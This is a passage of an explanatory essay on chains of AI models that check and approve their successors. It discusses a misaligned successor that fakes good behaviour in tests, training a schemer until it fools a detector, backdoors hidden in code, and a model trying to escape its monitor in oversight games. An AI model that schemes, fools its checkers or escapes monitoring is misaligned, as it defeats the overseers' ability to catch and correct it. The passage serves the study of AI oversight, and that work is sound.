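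The pharmacist needs to trust only her own forecast when she predicts a plan's consequences herself, but in Armstrong's scheme she has to trust the AI's forecast, and that trust depends on the chain of models vouching for it. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said the scheme reduces the hard problem of friendliness, an older name for alignment, to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

*AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair on the proposal, lists his serious reservations about it. If an AI anywhere in the chain turns out to be untrustworthy, people should gather what evidence they can and start again from scratch. If the chain can stop people from shutting it down, they can only negotiate and hope for the best. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, we are probably doomed.

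Even a working chain would be slow and expensive. Each AI could improve on its maker only as far as the maker could still understand it. Armstrong also doubted that the result would be close to the best possible future. The chain also needs a trustworthy first AI, and building one may be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence.

### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

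If Vinge's Principle is right, an AI can't vouch for a smarter successor by forecasting everything it will do. Arbital points out that an AI approving a successor's design doesn't know exactly what the successor will observe, what state its mind will be in or what it will do.

Its approval therefore has to rest on general reasons that cover all the successor's actions. An AI that checks the hospital's next ordering AI can't list the orders the new AI will place next winter. But it might be able to establish that the new AI will never exceed the budget, whatever the ward records show. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*.

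Some researchers have tried to make such reasons exact by studying agents that act only on proofs. An AI might try to approve its successor like this:

1. The successor acts only after proving that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to the second step. A consistent logical system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, and it can't prove this about an equally strong or stronger system. The AI could fully trust only a successor with a weaker logic, so the logic would have to get weaker with each model in the chain.

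Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents keep their good properties from one successor to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. But today's AIs are neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what they will do, so a chain built from them would have to rely mostly on tests.

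### Researchers who build researchers

An AI safety researcher has suggested a more recent version of the chain, made of simulated people. These simulations do a person's work, whereas the simulated overseer discussed earlier only predicts what a person would approve. The first AI imitates three months of work by an excellent researcher. Copies of it then build and check an AI that imitates six months of the same researcher's work, which builds one that imitates a year, and so on. After twelve doublings, the AI would imitate 1,024 years of work.

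Each successor would face situations only slightly different from those in which its makers had tested it. The proponent thinks that if it behaved well in three-month tests but very differently in a six-month job, it had probably been faking, so the checkers can concentrate on detecting that. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard one. Alignment would recover from small faults because the simulated researchers notice and repair them. He says he doesn't know whether real AIs work like this.

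He also aims to show only that the chain would be at least as safe as leaving human researchers in charge, not that it would be safe in absolute terms. Human oversight may provide little protection by then. If AIs complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, the person who approves the results can't really check them.

Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. If the judges of an essay contest always give the prize to the most reassuring essay, an AI trained on their choices will learn to reassure them. The proponent replied that he would check whether the AI changes its mind in response to evidence as the most reasonable people do, rather than train it to repeat people's current opinions. He would then let it think for much longer than those people can.

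Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. The proponent accepted the comparison but changed "controlling" to "creating". The people at the bottom couldn't stop the AIs at the top from doing something else, so they would have to trust those AIs. This makes an undetected mistake very serious, because nobody lower down could reverse it.

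Much of the argument was about what to do if the first simulation turns out to be scheming. A critic said that training the AI until the detector stops flagging it would probably just make it a better schemer. The proponent suggested using a second detector to check whether the training had worked. Another participant preferred to use the detector only to reject models, then train a new one by a different method. This gives the AI much less opportunity to learn to fool the detector, although a developer who rejects enough models will eventually find one that fools it by luck.

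Other critics doubted that the simulations could do the work. Some calculations must be done in order, so ten researchers with three months each can't always replace one researcher with six months. Researchers who work one after another have to fit everything they have learned into their notes. Combining safe parts also doesn't guarantee a safe whole. The proponent agreed that his scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had chosen it because it is simple to discuss. He expects the first AI researchers to train their successors much as people train AIs now, and to find better methods later.

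A successor can also go wrong without having faked anything. One critic imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. If the musician made terrible decisions, that wouldn't show the kindness had been an act, because the job needed skills that nobody had tested. I.T. access and drug orders may call for different judgement from the same AI, so checkers who look only for faking would miss part of the problem.

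### How errors add up

Suppose each check wrongly passes a misaligned successor 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. Over ten opportunities, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The check can fail each time a misaligned successor comes up for approval, so the risk depends on the number of misaligned candidates as well as the number of links. If one candidate in ten is misaligned and every good one passes, an accepted AI has a 0.55% chance of being misaligned, and a chain of ten has about a 5% chance of containing a misaligned AI. But if training keeps producing misaligned AIs, Armstrong's rule of starting again from scratch gives the check another chance to fail each time. After 14 such attempts at a single link, a misaligned AI has probably passed.

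Approving one misaligned AI may also be enough to ruin the rest of the chain, because that AI then checks the next one and could approve a successor that shares its aims. A later AI might be clever enough to see what was wrong with an earlier one, but if the earlier one chose it, its verdict isn't very reliable.

The hospital could ask a second model, from outside the chain, to review every approval. How much this helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes:

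| Second checker | Both miss a misaligned AI | At least one gets through in ten opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (one checker) | 40% |
| Makes independent mistakes, also 5% of the time | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Misses half of what the first misses | 2.5% | 22% |
| Misses everything the first misses | 5% | 40% |

Correlation between the links themselves can lower the chance of at least one mistake while making mistakes harder to catch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some disguise fools every link, and a 95% chance that it fools none. The chance of at least one mistake in ten links is then only 5%, compared with 40% for independent links. But when the disguise works, no link can catch what another missed, and the chain breaks without anyone noticing, as Armstrong feared.

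### When more steps help

The main reason for taking small steps is that they should make each check easier, but a fixed error rate leaves this out. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between language models. In each game, a *Guard* tries to keep control and a *Houdini* tries to get past it.

In *Mafia*, five villagers have to identify a secret killer among them. In *Debate*, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question. In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its tests, and the Guard inspects the program. In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company spends five simulated months trying to escape its monitor. Another model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

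The researchers rated each model's skill in both roles using the Elo system from chess. For general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated the chance that a chain would hold if the final AI's general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's, assuming the best number of steps:

| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
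|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

These success rates are low. Even the rate for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and the rates fall further as the final AI gets stronger.

To see why the number of steps matters, suppose that one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the chain has *n* steps, the Guard's chance of winning each one is

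*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap/*n* − advantage)/400)),

where the gap is the total difference in general ability, and the advantage is how far the Guard is ahead when both sides are equally capable. The Guard has to win every step, so the chance for the whole chain is *p*^*n*. With a gap of 800 points:

| Steps | Each step, if the Guard has a 400-point advantage | Whole chain, same advantage | Whole chain, no advantage |
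|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the Guard, splitting the gap into four steps makes success almost four times as likely. Eight steps do worse than four because there are more chances to fail. When the game is even or favours the Houdini, a single step is best. Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps grows with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for one range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps.

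A chain of models therefore helps most where checking is already easier than cheating. If an AI could usually fool a checker as capable as itself, the pharmacist shouldn't expect small steps to make that kind of oversight work.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues ran only single games, not whole chains. They fitted lines to the results, assumed that the lines never level off, and multiplied the chances for each step as if the steps were independent. The estimate for Backdoor Code seems surprisingly low, since even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but no better at disguising it. The Houdinis were also ordinary models, such as GPT-4o, that were told to misbehave, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from actually trying to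 escape.

Even if the process usually succeeds, developers who have to repeat it may eventually lose control. Engels and colleagues describe this with a *control half-life*, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to half. If developers start one new chain each year, and each chain has a 5% chance of permanent failure, the half-life is about 13.5 years.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

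A second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they share seven of their ten mistakes, they agree on 94%, and their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to reflect how confident each model is.

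They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An AI that vouches for a successor built in much the same way may therefore be unintentionally too lenient.

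Differences between models also matter when a weaker model trains a stronger one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could become more accurate than the weaker ones. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They attributed this to the strong models already having relevant knowledge, which even imperfect answers helped to bring out.

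Goel and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks. The strong students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after it, while their weaker teachers scored 79.2%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student could have answered with ideal training, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which supports the original explanation. But the trained student also answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and an ideally trained student would have got wrong, so the students had also learned from their teachers. They gained most on tasks where student and teacher had made different mistakes.

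This is encouraging for a chain that only needs to pass on skill, since errors don't have to accumulate at every link. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the students were learning to answer questions and had no reason to hide anything. A misaligned successor could learn all the right answers and still keep its misaligned aims.

The hospital would apparently benefit from checkers that differ from the AIs they check, but such checkers may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The tests were multiple-choice, the models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody knows exactly why the overlap grows. If the trend also holds for judging plans, buying the second checker from another company will protect the hospital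 less as models improve. Small steps between models may add to the problem, because a successor that differs only slightly from its checker is easier to understand but probably shares more of its blind spots.
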